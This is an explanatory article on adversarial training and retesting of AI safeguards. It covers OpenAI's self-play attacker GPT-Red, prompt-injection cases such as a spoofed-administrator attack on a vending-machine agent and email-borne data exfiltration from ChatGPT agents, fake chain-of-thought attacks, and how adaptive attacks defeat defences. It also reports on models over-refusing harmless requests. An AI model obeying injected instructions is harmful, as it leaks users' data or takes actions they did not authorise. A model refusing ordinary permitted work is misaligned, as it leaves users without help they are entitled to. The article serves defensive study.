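Adversarial training changes the model itself by training it on attacks, such as a hidden instruction in an email that an AI assistant reads for an editor, until it resists them. Whether that attack works depends largely on whether the model follows the instruction, so classifiers, filters and account checks, which leave the model unchanged, do little against it.

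### A contest between attacker and model

The idea comes from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a model mistake one object for another. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the training as a contest between someone who alters the input and someone who adjusts the model. Adapted to language models, their formula is

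min over *θ* of E [ max over *a* in *A*(*x*) of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *a*, *y*) ]

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- *x* is a task, such as summarising the morning's post, and *y* is the behaviour the provider wants, which is a summary and no stray emails.
- *a* is an attack, and *A*(*x*) is the set of attacks that the threat model allows for that task, such as any text in one incoming email. *x* + *a* is the task with the attack inserted.
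- *θ* (theta) stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts.
- *L* is the loss, a number that rises as the model's behaviour moves away from *y*.
- "Max" is the attacker's move, which is to pick the allowed attack with the highest loss.
- E is the average over all the tasks in the training data.
- "Min" is the provider's move, which is to change the weights so that this average falls.

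A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model responds as it should. Suppose the assistant behaves properly with probability 0.90 when it reads one malicious email, 0.67 with a second and 0.10 with a third. The losses are 0.11, 0.40 and 2.30, so the attacker picks the third email. If training raises the probability for that email to 0.82, its loss falls to 0.20. The second email now has the highest loss, so the attacker switches to it.

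With images, the attacker can calculate which changes to the pixels raise the loss fastest. Text is harder, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount or search every possible email. The provider has to rely on the best attack that a person or program can find, so the method's success depends on how good the attacker is. If the attacker in the example never thinks of the third email, training proceeds as though the worst loss were 0.40, and the model remains easy to hijack.

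### From one report to training data

Suppose an outside researcher reports that the publisher's assistant sends out the last chapter when an email contains text that imitates the assistant's own notes. The report includes real names, a working address and part of the novel. Staff replace these with invented details, because a model can memorise its training data and repeat it to strangers. If the report were about a jailbreak, they would also remove the dangerous answer.

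Next, they write the response they want, in which the assistant summarises the post, sends nothing, and perhaps warns the editor about the odd email. This follows a general rule that OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by their source. The provider's instructions come first, then those of the company that built the product, then the user's. Text that the model merely reads comes last. Staff can train the model to copy the written response, or use reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards good responses.

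As with a classifier, one example is not enough, so staff generate variants that change the wording, the language, the place where the text appears and the attacker's aim, such as deleting a file or altering a payment. They also add harmless requests that look similar. For instance, the printer may email to ask for the last chapter after the editor has told the assistant to send the printer whatever it needs. Without such examples, the model could learn never to send anything that an email mentions.

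Staff need to keep some of the attacks out of training so that they can test the retrained model on them. They should hold back whole families, such as every attack disguised as a message from an administrator. A random selection would be a poor test, because nearly every attack in it would closely resemble one in the training data.

They then train the model on the remaining attacks, mixed with ordinary tasks so it keeps its existing skills. Afterwards, they run the held-back attacks, the harmless lookalikes and the usual tests of writing, coding and reasoning. If the model now resists the administrator attacks but refuses to forward the printer's chapter, they still need to correct that refusal.

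The provider also has to check each new model, because the new model may answer requests that its predecessor refused. SecureBio found this with an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why people's reports are too few

Even the injection contest of late 2025 yielded only a few thousand successful attacks, some of them nearly identical. OpenAI says exercises with human testers take too long to organise and can't supply the volume or variety of attacks that training needs. A model trained on a small, fixed collection of attacks soon overfits, meaning it learns the particular patterns in that collection and still fails when an attacker adapts.

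A reported attack also stops being useful for training once the model resists it, because the loss on that attack is then low and further training on it changes almost nothing. The provider then needs attacks that work against the improved model, and nobody has reported those yet.

Researchers have tried for years to automate the supply of attacks. In 2023, Ge, Zhou and colleagues at Meta published *MART*, in which one language model wrote attacks, another answered them, and the researchers retrained both on the results. After four rounds, the share of unsafe answers had fallen by up to 84.7%. The models were weak by today's standards and the attacks were single prompts, but researchers still alternate between attacker and defender in this way.

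Google DeepMind applied a version of this method to Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes several programs that continuously attacked successive versions of the model. The attacker planted text in material that Gemini would read, and tried to make it send out private information about the user. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks, teaching it to complete the user's original request. The model became harder to hijack with little loss of ordinary ability. The researchers also found that defences which stopped a fixed set of attacks often failed once the attack programs could adapt, and that more capable models were not necessarily more secure.

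Gemini 2.5 Pro was nevertheless the least resistant of the 13 models in the injection contest later that year. It might have done worse without the training, but the contest wasn't designed to test that. One possible explanation for its result is that the training attacks were too narrow. OpenAI counts Google's report among earlier work that either used attackers with no special training or trained them on narrow goals in few settings.

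OpenAI's earlier effort covered only the agent in its Atlas browser, which can click and type on a user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained an attacker with reinforcement learning and repeatedly found and patched attacks. In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's boss a letter of resignation. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks like this and released it to Atlas users, but said it didn't expect prompt injection ever to be fully solved.

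### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends this approach to many kinds of task. OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks learn at the same time. Each round has six steps:

1. The training program selects a task, a defender model to carry it out, and a place where an attacker could plant text, such as one search result.
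2. It gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender leak simulated private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, studies what happened and revises it. When it is satisfied or out of time, it submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules.
5. The defender resumes its task with the submitted attack in place.
6. The program calculates a reward for each side and adjusts both models.

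For prompt injection, GPT-Red is rewarded if its attack is valid and achieves the goal. The defender is rewarded if it ignores the attack and finishes the original task. Both can fail at once, for example when the defender ignores a malicious email but never writes the summary it was asked for.

To keep the attacks realistic, the rules let GPT-Red alter one tool's output or a few unimportant files, but not the user's standing instructions. It usually receives the user's latest message and the text it is about to replace. After a trial, it sometimes also receives a full record of what the defender did, including the probabilities the defender assigned to each word, which a real attacker would rarely have.

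OpenAI also included jailbreaks. In these rounds, a grader scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible. GPT-Red tries to raise the score, and the defender tries to lower it. The checks reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, since the attacker would learn nothing new. They also reject attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

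OpenAI tested parts of this design separately. Given the same number of tries, an attacker that revised its earlier attempts succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts. In an experiment with a smaller defender, training against a self-play attacker produced faster gains and a more resistant model than training against fixed attackers. The gains extended to attacks outside the training set. This experiment is better evidence that self-play itself helps than any comparison between finished products, which differ in many other ways.

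With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. Beutel and colleagues had rewarded variety to prevent this, but OpenAI used many defenders with different weaknesses, so that a single trick would not beat them all. When OpenAI trained an early attacker against nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others, which suggests that the attacker was tailoring them to each defender. For the finished GPT-Red, the evidence that attacks vary within a single task comes mostly from staff reading them.

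During training, the attacker's success rate rose and fell as the attacker found new approaches and defenders learned to resist them. Early attacks simply told the defender to disregard its instructions. Later ones included what OpenAI calls fake chain-of-thought, planted text that imitates the defender's private reasoning so closely that the defender continues it as its own. Another research group independently found the same class of attack.

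OpenAI trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5, using about as much compute as it used for the reinforcement learning of one of its recent main models. OpenAI calls this the largest documented safety training run.

### How well GPT-Red attacks

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on its own copy of the scenarios from the late 2025 injection contest, none of which had been used in training. GPT-Red found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants.

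Part of this lead comes from being able to try attacks on the target first. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test its attacks. GPT-Red did better still under the same conditions, so its training also helped. OpenAI warns that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't produce.

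In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten unfamiliar tasks, carrying lessons from one task to the next. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-Red kept finding attacks after GPT-5.5 stopped making progress.

The most realistic test involved Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers through the messaging service Slack. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of Vendy and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got Vendy to order something worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

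The attack used false sender details to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator. Ordinary software could remove this weakness by checking who sent a message before changing a price, however the model interprets the text. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) recommends this kind of check for every action an agent takes. OpenAI reported the flaws, and by mid-July new safeguards for Vendy were in testing.

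### What the training did for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had GPT-Red write prompt injections for GPT-5.6's training. The company measured how often each attack worked, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back everything involving coding agents, along with one dataset from each kind of task, such as web search. On these held-back tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and 89% in the best case.

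OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or one in 2,000. But this figure averages all of GPT-Red's attempts, including the poor ones, while the held-back tests concern indirect injections and include attacks that OpenAI had selected for their strength. Both results can therefore be true, and the held-back results are closer to what a determined attacker with a good collection of attacks would see.

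Indirect injections also worked more often across all attempts. TechRepublic reports that they succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against the mid-sized Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the smallest. Sol, the most capable model, was therefore slightly easier to hijack than the other two.

The improvement over earlier models was still large. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of fake chain-of-thought attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. When OpenAI replayed the human-written attacks from the late 2025 contest, none worked on GPT-5.6. However, the two models differ in many ways besides their exposure to GPT-Red. Models in between had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, starting with GPT-5.2 according to OpenAI's paper or GPT-5.3 according to its announcement.

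### Later models

OpenAI scaled up the same approach for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Figures for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two less powerful models that reached ChatGPT users on 7 October, come from 鲍, in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Converted to failure rates, the results are:

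| Model | Direct injections that worked | Indirect injections that worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01% | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.21% | 4.20% |

Astra's gain did not fully carry over to the cheaper models. Assuming OpenAI ran the same test on both, GPT-6 Luna did worse on indirect injections than GPT-5.6 Luna (2.94%). Many people will therefore use models that are noticeably easier to hijack than the one with the best published result.

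OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that attackers can't use it, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating these tests. The best outside check comes from Gray Swan, which ran 1,810 selected attacks from its early 2026 contests. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one attack worked was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra.

### Resistance to unfamiliar attacks

Critics of adversarial training argue that it only teaches a model to recognise attacks it has already seen. Gray Swan's results partly support them. GPT-5.6 withstood every human attack from late 2025, but an attacker with 15 tries had a better than one-in-four chance of succeeding with attacks from a few months later. The newer set may have been harder, because Gray Swan had picked strong attacks that covered coding and control of a computer as well as other tools. Still, attackers change their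 methods, and a perfect score on older attacks seems to be weak evidence that a model will resist newer ones.

Astra's improvement was also smaller on outsiders' attacks. Its failure rate was one-eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's on GPT-Red's indirect injections, but about a third of Sol's on Gray Swan's attacks. The GPT-Red test averages single attempts, while Gray Swan's allows 15. If the attempts were independent, which is only roughly true, Gray Swan's figures would be about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, a factor of 3.5. OpenAI also says Gray Swan tested Astra with its safeguards enabled, so training may not account for all of even this smaller improvement.

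The benefit also didn't spread to jailbreaks. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, long conversations and images than on text-based injections. In results OpenAI considers provisional, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted jailbreaks over several exchanges about as well as GPT-5.5, despite the large gains on injections. GPT-Red can make image attacks, such as a realistic coffee-shop receipt containing a false web address. But according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), OpenAI still relies on human testers for images and longer conversations.

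Other evidence suggests that models also learn to resist attacks unlike those they were trained on. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the injections aimed at coding agents, although OpenAI had excluded all such tasks from the adversarial training. Astra resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than earlier models in a test whose attackers OpenAI had not used for training. OpenAI describes those attackers as quite different from the ones it did use.

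OpenAI also tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and Astra refused most of the set. The comparison with older models is less informative because the attackers wrote these prompts specifically to jailbreak those models.

Some of the protection from this training seems to carry over to other attackers, which critics deny, but the critics seem to be right that tests with a provider's own attacker overstate the protection. The training appears to help most against attacks like GPT-Red's, less against attacks by skilled people, and perhaps hardly at all against kinds of attack it did not include.

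### Refusing too much

The other common objection is that a model trained on attacks will become suspicious of everyone. Nothing in the formula prevents this, because it counts only the loss on attacked tasks. If the right response to every attack in the data is a refusal, a model can reach a very low loss by refusing everything. Providers therefore add the harmless requests to the calculation:

total loss = loss on attacks + *λ* × loss on harmless requests

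*λ* (lambda) sets the penalty for needless refusals. If *λ* is zero, training gives the model no incentive to help anyone, and a very large *λ* leaves little incentive to resist attacks.

The danger of over-refusal is smaller for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. An assistant that refuses to summarise the editor's emails because one is malicious has not done what the editor asked, so it doesn't earn the reward given to GPT-Red's defenders. In the jailbreak rounds, the defender's score depends on how harmful its answer is, and a refusal is about as harmless as an answer can be. Protection against over-refusal of jailbreak-like requests therefore has to come from the rest of the training.

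OpenAI acknowledges that a model can look safer by doing less. It tested GPT-5.6 on general abilities and on harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse, and says the training did not affect ordinary performance. It reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and is less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgmental warnings. If that holds outside OpenAI's tests, Astra's overall safety gain does not come from refusing more, although adversarial training could still cause some refusals that other changes more than offset.

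Users may have a different impression because they use the whole system, not just the model. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's computer-security safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models, and that this makes the system harder to use for people doing nothing harmful. It expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt legitimate work too, including some not obviously related to security. Much of this disruption comes from classifiers and monitoring, which a provider can adjust without retraining the model. But OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, so a security researcher whose account is wrongly flagged will get more refusals from the model itself.

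鲍 reports that OpenAI observed a subtler kind of overcaution in tests of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The models sometimes treated obstacles that were part of a test as prompt injections. It isn't clear that adversarial training caused this, but training on an enormous number of planted instructions could plausibly make a model flag them where there are none. An AI assistant in an office that made the same mistake would ignore a genuine warning that a file is off limits, and a test that counts only refusals would miss the error.

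## Testing whether a fix has worked

After changing a classifier or retraining a model, a provider still has to find out whether the change works. A thorough retest has five steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Replay the reported attack.
2. Try close variants of it.
3. Ask a fresh tester, who knows how the fix works, to get past it.
4. Measure how many harmless requests the system now blocks.
5. Release the fix and watch live traffic.

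### Replaying the attack and its variants

Staff should replay the attack on the old version of the system as well as the new one. If the attack fails on both, something else about the test has changed, such as the account or the standing instructions, and the failure on the new version is not evidence that the fix works.

The number of replays staff need depends on how often the attack worked before the fix. Suppose the question about the funeral got the chatbot to reveal the murderer 30% of the time. If the fix did nothing, ten replays would all fail only about 3% of the time, so ten failures are good evidence of a change. But if the question worked only 5% of the time, ten replays on an unrepaired chatbot would all fail 60% of the time. Staff would need 59 replays to bring that chance below 5%.

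Variants take more work because there are so many of them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI handled this when it compared the safeguards of leading models. The researchers expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, since providers patch prompts that circulate widely, so they wrote new prompts based on the same ideas. This gave them 67 building blocks, which combine into more than 100 million attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 that an experienced red teamer put together.

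Trying all 1,500 attacks with all 360 harmful requests on four models would have taken 2.16 million runs, so the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests in each of five subjects, which took 240,000 runs. Attacks that worked on at least half of the eight were tried on 24 new requests, and those that passed that round were tried on all 72 requests for the subject. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72. A provider could screen variants of an attack in the same way after a fix. It would miss few serious attacks, because a jailbreak that works 75% of the time passes the eight-request screen about 97% of the time.

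Variants should also cover subjects other than the one in the report. Ten of the red teamer's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, the number was similar or higher on Grok 4.5. Someone who retested only biology would have concluded that the safeguards had greatly improved.

The choice of variants also greatly affects the result. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the red teamer's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The red teamer mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more effectively.

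### Why two success rates may not be comparable

A provider usually reports the result of a retest as the attack success rates before and after the fix. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many such comparisons are unsound. They liken them to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. An attack success rate estimates a probability that depends on the requests, the definition of success, and the conditions of the attack. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable probabilities and the tests measure both accurately.

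The name "attack success rate" is misleading, because researchers often use it for the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack worked, not the share of attacks that worked. In one paper that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new jailbreak method had a success rate of 89% and an older one had 31%. The older method got one reply per request, while the new one got 392 and needed only the most promising of them to succeed. An attack that works 1% of the time will work at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

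To measure the effect of repetition alone, the researchers sent each harmful request to Llama 2, an old Meta model, 50 times without a jailbreak. They set the model to choose its words very randomly. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Another study had tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The best scored 88%, and most of the others scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges.

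The target's randomness setting can also affect the results. In a related experiment, about 20% of requests succeeded on a single try at almost every level of randomness. With 49 tries, the success rate rose as the replies became more random. More randomness gave some requests a small chance of success where they had had almost none, and a small chance adds up over 49 tries. A provider that changes the randomness setting along with the safeguard could therefore mistake the effect of one for that of the other.

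The requests used in a test may not be harmful. One set of prompts used to measure violations of providers' rules includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten of the set's prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that an answer would clearly break the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would be harmless for two. A model that simply gives helpful answers could therefore have a high attack success rate on this set.

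Judges are another source of error. If the true success rate is *α*, the measured rate will on average be

*T* × *α* + *F* × (1 − *α*)

*T* is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes, and *F* is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose half of attacks succeed both before and after a fix. Before the fix, *T* is 90% and *F* is 30%, so the measured success rate is 60%. After the fix, the model words its replies differently, and *T* falls to 76% and *F* to 16%. The measured rate drops to 46%, although the real rate has not changed. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, so checking its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

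Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to report a judge's errors separately for each model. Timm and colleagues did this by having five experts label 600 replies by hand and comparing their labels with the judge's. The judge missed some jailbreaks, but this did not change the ranking of the models.

Partial answers cause a similar difficulty. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) scored the same 3,312 tests in two ways. The attack success rate was 22.6% when each attack counted as either a success or a failure, but 52.7% when partial leaks received credit.

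A provider can test a fix by running the old and new versions side by side, with the same requests, judge, settings and number of tries. This is easy if the provider still has the old version. Outsiders often don't have it, so they can rarely check a claim that a fix halved an attack's success rate.

### What repeated tries add

The earlier formula, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, gives the chance that at least one of *k* independent tries succeeds when each succeeds with probability *p*.

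OpenAI's figure for the success rate of direct prompt injections against GPT-5.6 Sol is 0.05%. At that rate, an attacker has about a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries, and a 99% chance in 10,000. An attacker can easily automate that many tries if nothing stops them.

Real tries are not independent, however, because some of the attacks behind that average are much better than others. Suppose one attack in 2,000 always works and the rest never do, so the average is still 0.05%. Someone who repeats one randomly chosen attack 1,000 times has only a 0.05% chance of success, because an attack that fails once will always fail, whereas someone who tries 1,000 different attacks has the full 39% chance.

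Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later tries more likely to succeed than the formula implies. Account bans reduce an attacker's chances, since someone who repeatedly sets off the monitors may lose access before a try succeeds. The formula therefore shows that a tiny failure rate can still matter, but it doesn't predict what a particular attacker will achieve.

### When no attack succeeds

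Providers hope to see no successes. If the true success rate is *p*, then *n* independent tries will all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after *n* failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. After 100 failures the limit is 3%, and after 1,000 it is 0.3%. To support a claim that an attack works less than 0.05% of the time, staff would need about 6,000 tries without a success.

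This limit applies only to the kind of attack tested, so the result is not evidence that the fix works against other kinds. Repeated or nearly identical tests also provide less evidence than their number suggests, so 1,000 runs of the same ten prompts may be closer to ten independent tests than to 1,000.

Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't claim that the two models are secure. If none of 1,000 random combinations works as a universal jailbreak, up to about 0.3% of all combinations still could, which is roughly 300,000 out of 100 million. Where the researchers found nothing, they give the minimum amount that an attacker using their method would probably have to spend.

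FAR.AI's tests also left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies, such as UK AISI's automated technique. UK AISI could develop its attacks while testing them on the model, whereas FAR.AI had fixed its attacks in advance. This difference may help explain why UK AISI repeatedly broke GPT-5.6's computer-security safeguards.

The same arithmetic applies to testing time. Testers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's newest classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, which shows at best that similar testers would find fewer than one every 580 hours or so.

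### Attackers who know about the fix

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much fixed tests miss. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using methods adapted to each one. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although most of their developers had reported that almost no attacks got through.

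Two of the defences were designed to keep the model focused on the user's task. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. For a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time.

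Knowing how a defence worked helped the attacker, which is a good reason to tell retesters how a fix works. One defence relied on a hidden check for signs of an injection. The search succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about this check, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

People did even better than programs. More than 500 competed to break some of the defences. Together they succeeded in every one of a selected group of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues also advise the developers of a defence to attack it by hand, because developers often know best where it is weak. This is sensible, but the person who wrote a fix has already dealt with the attacks they could think of, so a provider still needs somebody else to test it.

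These failure rates may overstate how easily the defences would fail in practice. The researchers assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power and did not try to measure how much effort each attack took. A defence that fails under those conditions may still stop some casual attackers, as they acknowledge in the case of filters. They also mostly tested defences one at a time, whereas a provider's product combines several with monitoring and bans. However, combining filters did not stop their attacks.

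Chouldechova and colleagues' standard implies that the 1% and 95% figures measure different things, because an adaptive attacker gets many chances to improve. That difference supports the main argument, because developers had presented similarly low figures as evidence of security even though they had mostly tested fixed attacks or attacks not designed to beat their defence.

### A repair that did not hold

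On 18 June 2025, the security firm Radware reported that an email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent leak private information from a user's inbox. The user only had to ask the agent to summarise the day's emails. OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the flaw, and marked it as resolved on 3 September, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*. The flaw was public by 18 September, the date of the OECD's AI incident database entry, *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025).

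Eight days later, Radware sent OpenAI a second report. Radware's *ZombieAgent* explains that OpenAI had limited what ChatGPT could do with web addresses, which earlier attacks had used to send data out. The new attack leaked data without breaking that limit. It could also leave lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory, so the leak continued in later conversations. Bugcrowd, which handles reports for OpenAI's bounty, reproduced the attack on 30 September and passed it on. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, and Radware (2026) announced it on 8 January.

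The second timeline comes from Radware, which sells protection for AI agents, though OpenAI confirmed to The Record that it had received the first report through its bounty. If the accounts are accurate, the repair blocked one way of getting data out but left another open, so OpenAI could have replayed Radware's original email repeatedly and concluded that the repair worked. Zvika Babo, who had also worked on the first report, found the other way. He knew what the original attack needed, and a provider should look for that sort of knowledge in whoever carries out step 3.

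OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link*, published later in January 2026, describes a broader safeguard. The agent may open an address automatically only if a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise the agent has to try another site or the user gets a warning. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets.

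OpenAI doesn't say whether this safeguard was the December repair. It should be harder to get around than a rule against one method, because it is based on what an attacker needs to achieve. OpenAI promises only that the safeguard prevents an agent from quietly leaking data through the web address itself, not that the contents of a web page are trustworthy. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and says it monitors for new ways of evading the protection.

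### Measuring expert effort

A success rate is not much use for describing safeguards that almost nobody can break. UK AISI instead records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In its comparison of two models, they needed 10 minutes for one and more than seven hours for the other. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. By then, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the answers it obtained with them were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

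In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The subject was different and the testers had gained months of experience since the seven-hour test, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards had weakened.

Davies, who leads the team, calls time a "pretty rough metric". One reason is that search times depend partly on luck. If both models had the same constant hourly chance of being jailbroken, the later search would still take at least 40 times as long as the earlier one in about one of every 41 pairs of tests. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but one pair of times isn't enough to tell whether the later model was 40 times harder to break or only five.

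The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on what the testers already know. The team had to invent the seven-hour attack, but they might now break a similar model in minutes. If a team takes seven hours to find the first jailbreak and one hour to find another after the fix, the fix may have been weak, or the team may have learned a lot in the first seven hours. A second team of similar skill would help, but such people are scarce.

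Even so, the differences between companies are large enough to matter. Davies gives times ranging from about 30 minutes to about five hours for recent models from different providers. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts, so the times are more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting how long a real attacker would need.

### Harmless requests and live traffic

To measure false positives, staff can run the same harmless requests through the old and new versions and read the ones that only the new version blocks. A random sample of ordinary conversations shows how many users the fix will affect. A smaller set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about funerals in other novels, shows which kinds of request the fix blocks by mistake.

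The 3/*n* rule also applies to false positives. If the new version blocks none of 300 ordinary requests, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1%. In a product with a million conversations a day, that would mean 10,000 needless refusals. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked so ordinary that filters could not have caught them without blocking a lot more harmless text.

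False positives can also weaken security. OpenAI decided not to restrict its agents to well-known sites, partly because people who see frequent warnings learn to click through them without thinking. Its safeguard also warns users about unfamiliar addresses, so it has the same problem to a lesser degree.

The last step is to release the fix and monitor live traffic, which includes attacks and harmless requests that nobody at the provider would have thought of. Staff can search new conversations for the reported technique and its variants, look for accounts that start triggering other safeguards, and check whether complaints about refusals rise.

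But a lack of detected attacks in live traffic is hard to interpret. Staff know how many attacks they made in a test, but not how many people tried the technique in live traffic, so they have no *n* to put into the formula. The monitor may also miss the same attacks as the repaired classifier if both were trained on the same examples. Staff can check this by sending known attacks through ordinary accounts and counting how many the monitor catches.

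## Independence, publication and legal duties

A provider can complete a retest and tell nobody the result, and it can also decide not to repair the flaw. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, even FAR.AI has no guarantee that a provider will act on its findings.

### What makes a provider act

Some of the pressure comes from a provider's own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous ability and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in computer security. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A written rule helps staff who want to delay a release until the safeguards are ready. But OpenAI wrote the framework, decides when a model has reached a level, and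 can change the rules.

Government pressure can work faster. After the export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic blocked a jailbreak that it considered borderline. It also promised the US government early access to major new models, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and a chance to test the safeguards it builds in response. The last promise is valuable because it lets someone other than the provider check a fix. But the episode is poor evidence that governments push providers to fix the right flaws, since the reported jailbreak seems to have been minor.

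### What system cards disclose

Much of what the public learns about outside testing comes from system cards, the documents in which providers describe a new model's tests and safeguards. These cards sometimes include unflattering results, such as UK AISI's repeated jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 and Gray Swan's successful attacks on GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio's separate report on GPT-6.2 Astra described a failure in an early version and the change that followed.

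In their published accounts of red teaming, providers say who did the testing and roughly what the testers found. They have good reason to leave out the working attacks, but without them readers can't repeat the tests. Readers also can't tell how many other findings providers left out.

Testers' contracts partly determine what gets left out. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, who need its written approval before they publish. OpenAI reviews their drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Its definition of confidential information covers any version of a model that the public can't use by the proposed publication date, along with that version's outputs and any work the testers produced with it. Testers therefore need permission to tell anyone about a serious failure that they find in an early version and OpenAI fixes before release.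 Without that permission, the public would not learn of some of the most useful outside testing. OpenAI can give permission, and presumably did for SecureBio.

OpenAI was more open about its review of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It had trained the model for dangerous tasks to estimate the worst that an attacker could do with it, and asked outside experts to criticise the method. OpenAI then recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. System cards would be better evidence if providers used them to explain which red teamers' findings they had acted on and why they had rejected the rest, at least where they can describe the findings without giving away an attack.

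### Assessors inside the companies

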